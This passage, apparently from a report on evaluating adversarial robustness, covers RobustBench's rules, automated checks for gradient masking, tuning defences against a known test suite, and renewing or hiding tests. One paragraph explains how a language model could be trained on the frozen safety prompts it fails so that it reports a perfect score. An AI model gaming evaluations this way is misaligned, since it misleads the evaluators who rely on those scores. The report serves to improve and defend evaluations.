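RobustBench keeps many such defences off its leaderboard. Its three eligibility rules exclude models with zero gradients, randomness or an optimisation loop, all of which standard attacks handle badly. Croce and colleagues explain that when gradients are zero, evaluators must use weaker attacks or a substitute designed for the defence, and that with an optimisation loop, gradients require a lot of computation or are difficult to compute. For randomised models, the definition of robust accuracy also changes. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that some excluded defences are useful, such as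 those with provable guarantees.

Ensemble everything everywhere and DiffPure are both randomised, so neither is eligible. Developers can still run AutoAttack themselves and compare the result with the leaderboard, as the developers of both defences did. The software warns users when a model breaks a rule, and readers should treat any leaderboard comparison for such a model as unreliable.

For eligible models, RobustBench's maintainers rerun the evaluation and mark an entry as unverified if its developers don't supply the model. The warning based on Square Attack covers some remaining cases, but a defence may defeat that attack too. The version of AutoAttack for randomised models runs only the two APGD attacks, so it can't trigger this warning.

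The last safeguard is to invite outside attacks and rank each model by its lowest score. MeanSparse met the eligibility rules but lost first place this way. RobustBench attributes its lower score to both versions of APGD with BPDA. Both are AutoAttack's own methods, and changing how they compute the gradient was enough to correct the ranking.

Outside attackers choose which models to examine. An adaptive attack may lower one model's score by two points, while a similarly ranked model whose robustness was overestimated by the same amount keeps its score because nobody has tested it this way. Ranking models by the lowest score any attack has produced is still better than ignoring the new evidence, but the fairest procedure would be to test every model near the top with similar effort.

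### Automated checks for masking

Adaptive attacks take expert time, so evaluators would like an automatic check to tell them which models need one. AUTO-ART, Talluri's testing software, looks for three signs:

- the gradient of the error with respect to the image has an average size above 0.1
- attacks with and without gradients differ in success by more than 0.15
- small random changes to the image alter the gradient by more than a set amount

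The software reports masking if at least two of the three appear. Talluri reports that the software detected 11 of 12 known cases, or 92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 100%. The exact binomial method named in the paper gives a lower bound of about 62%. If 20 masked defences were submitted to a leaderboard, the software would miss one or two of them at a detection rate of 92% and about seven at 64%.

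Even this interval is too optimistic for new defences, because Talluri chose the 0.1 threshold to reach that detection rate on the same 12 cases. All the tests used CIFAR-10. Talluri also notes that the gradient measure is less informative when part of the model isn't differentiable, which is one of the situations where evaluators need it most.

The gradient measure has a more basic weakness. It flags large gradients, so a model whose gradients have vanished passes. A model may also have large gradients because it isn't very robust, without any masking. On the ten leaderboard models, the measure rises from about 0.04 for the strongest to 0.14 for the weakest, and the software flags only the two weakest. One of those flags, on the model by Wong and colleagues, may be a false alarm. That model was already in RobustBench's collection when Croce and colleagues reported that their own warning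 had marked only one model, a different one.

Zhang and colleagues used a check that tests the attack instead of the model. The evaluator replaces the classifier's last layer and retrains it so that every test image has a known adversarial example within the permitted limit. A competent attack should then succeed on every image. The original evaluation of Ensemble everything everywhere passed only 60% of the time, which would have been a clear warning that its attack was too weak. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because the real model's adversarial examples may be harder to find than the planted ones.

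Informal signs of robustness can also mislead. Attacks on the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence produced changes that people could recognise, such as cat features when the target class was cat. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took this as support for their defence because robust models often behave this way. Zhang and colleagues' results show that attacks on a model can produce recognisable changes even when it has very little robustness.

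### Tuning against a known suite

Masking can happen without any intent to deceive. Developers try many versions of a defence and keep the one that scores best, and a version can score well because it is robust or because it has more slack.

Suppose a developer tries 20 versions whose true robustness varies with a standard deviation of 1 point. Slack varies independently with a standard deviation of s points, and both follow normal distributions. The best of 20 scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain from choosing it is:

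1.87 × √(1 + s²)

Slack makes up a fraction s²/(1 + s²) of that gain. If s is 0.5, as it might be for similar versions of adversarial training, the gain is 2.1 points and a fifth of it is slack. If s is 10, the gain is 18.8 points and 99% of it is slack. So tuning against the suite is fairly harmless when the suite has similar slack on every version, but very misleading for a new kind of defence.

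While developing their defence, Fort and Lakshminarayanan used AutoAttack's first two attacks for quick tests, though they avoided tuning against the final version for randomised models. They compared five variants of CrossMax on a group of ten small networks at a perturbation limit of 4/255. Four variants scored between 0% and 4%, and the one they chose scored 22%. CrossMax later turned out to mask gradients, so the comparison may have selected the variant that masked them most.

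Training against a public suite is a bigger problem when the suite contains frozen inputs than when it contains attack procedures. Adversarial training uses methods similar to AutoAttack's, but AutoAttack computes new perturbations when the model changes, so memorising old ones doesn't help. With frozen prompts, a developer could find the 100 out of 500 that a model fails, train it to refuse those, and report a perfect score even if the model did no better on new prompts. Evaluators should therefore supplement a fixed suite for language models with adaptive evaluation, which can tailor attacks to each model's safeguards.

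### Renewing and withholding tests

Renewing the suite removes the advantage of having tuned against the old one. The main drawback is that evaluators have to rerun older models before they can rank them alongside new ones. RobustBench could do this for many of its models, which it keeps available for download. Croce and colleagues say they would adopt a new standard attack if it consistently beat AutoAttack on a wide set of models with a similar amount of computation. If the suite were renewed on a fixed schedule, a new defence could still defeat every attack in use until the next renewal.

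Keeping tests hidden works best for frozen inputs, because developers can't train on prompts or images they haven't seen. It works less well if developers can submit repeatedly and see each score, because they can then use the scores to choose among versions, as in the calculation above. Evaluators can limit this by allowing few submissions and keeping a second hidden set for the final ranking.

Keeping attack procedures secret helps much less. Ensemble everything everywhere kept 54% accuracy against 500 steps of ordinary projected gradient descent, which was already a public method. Its masked gradients would also have hindered a secret attack of the same kind. To get around the masking, someone had to inspect the defence and remove CrossMax from the gradient computation.

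Publishing the attack also lets others find mistakes in it. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' evaluation ran several attacks in sequence and measured each one's perturbation from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image. The total change could reach ten times the permitted limit, so the reported accuracy was not a valid upper bound. Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the error. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the final images from their main attack and used a separate program to check them against the original images and the unmodified defence.
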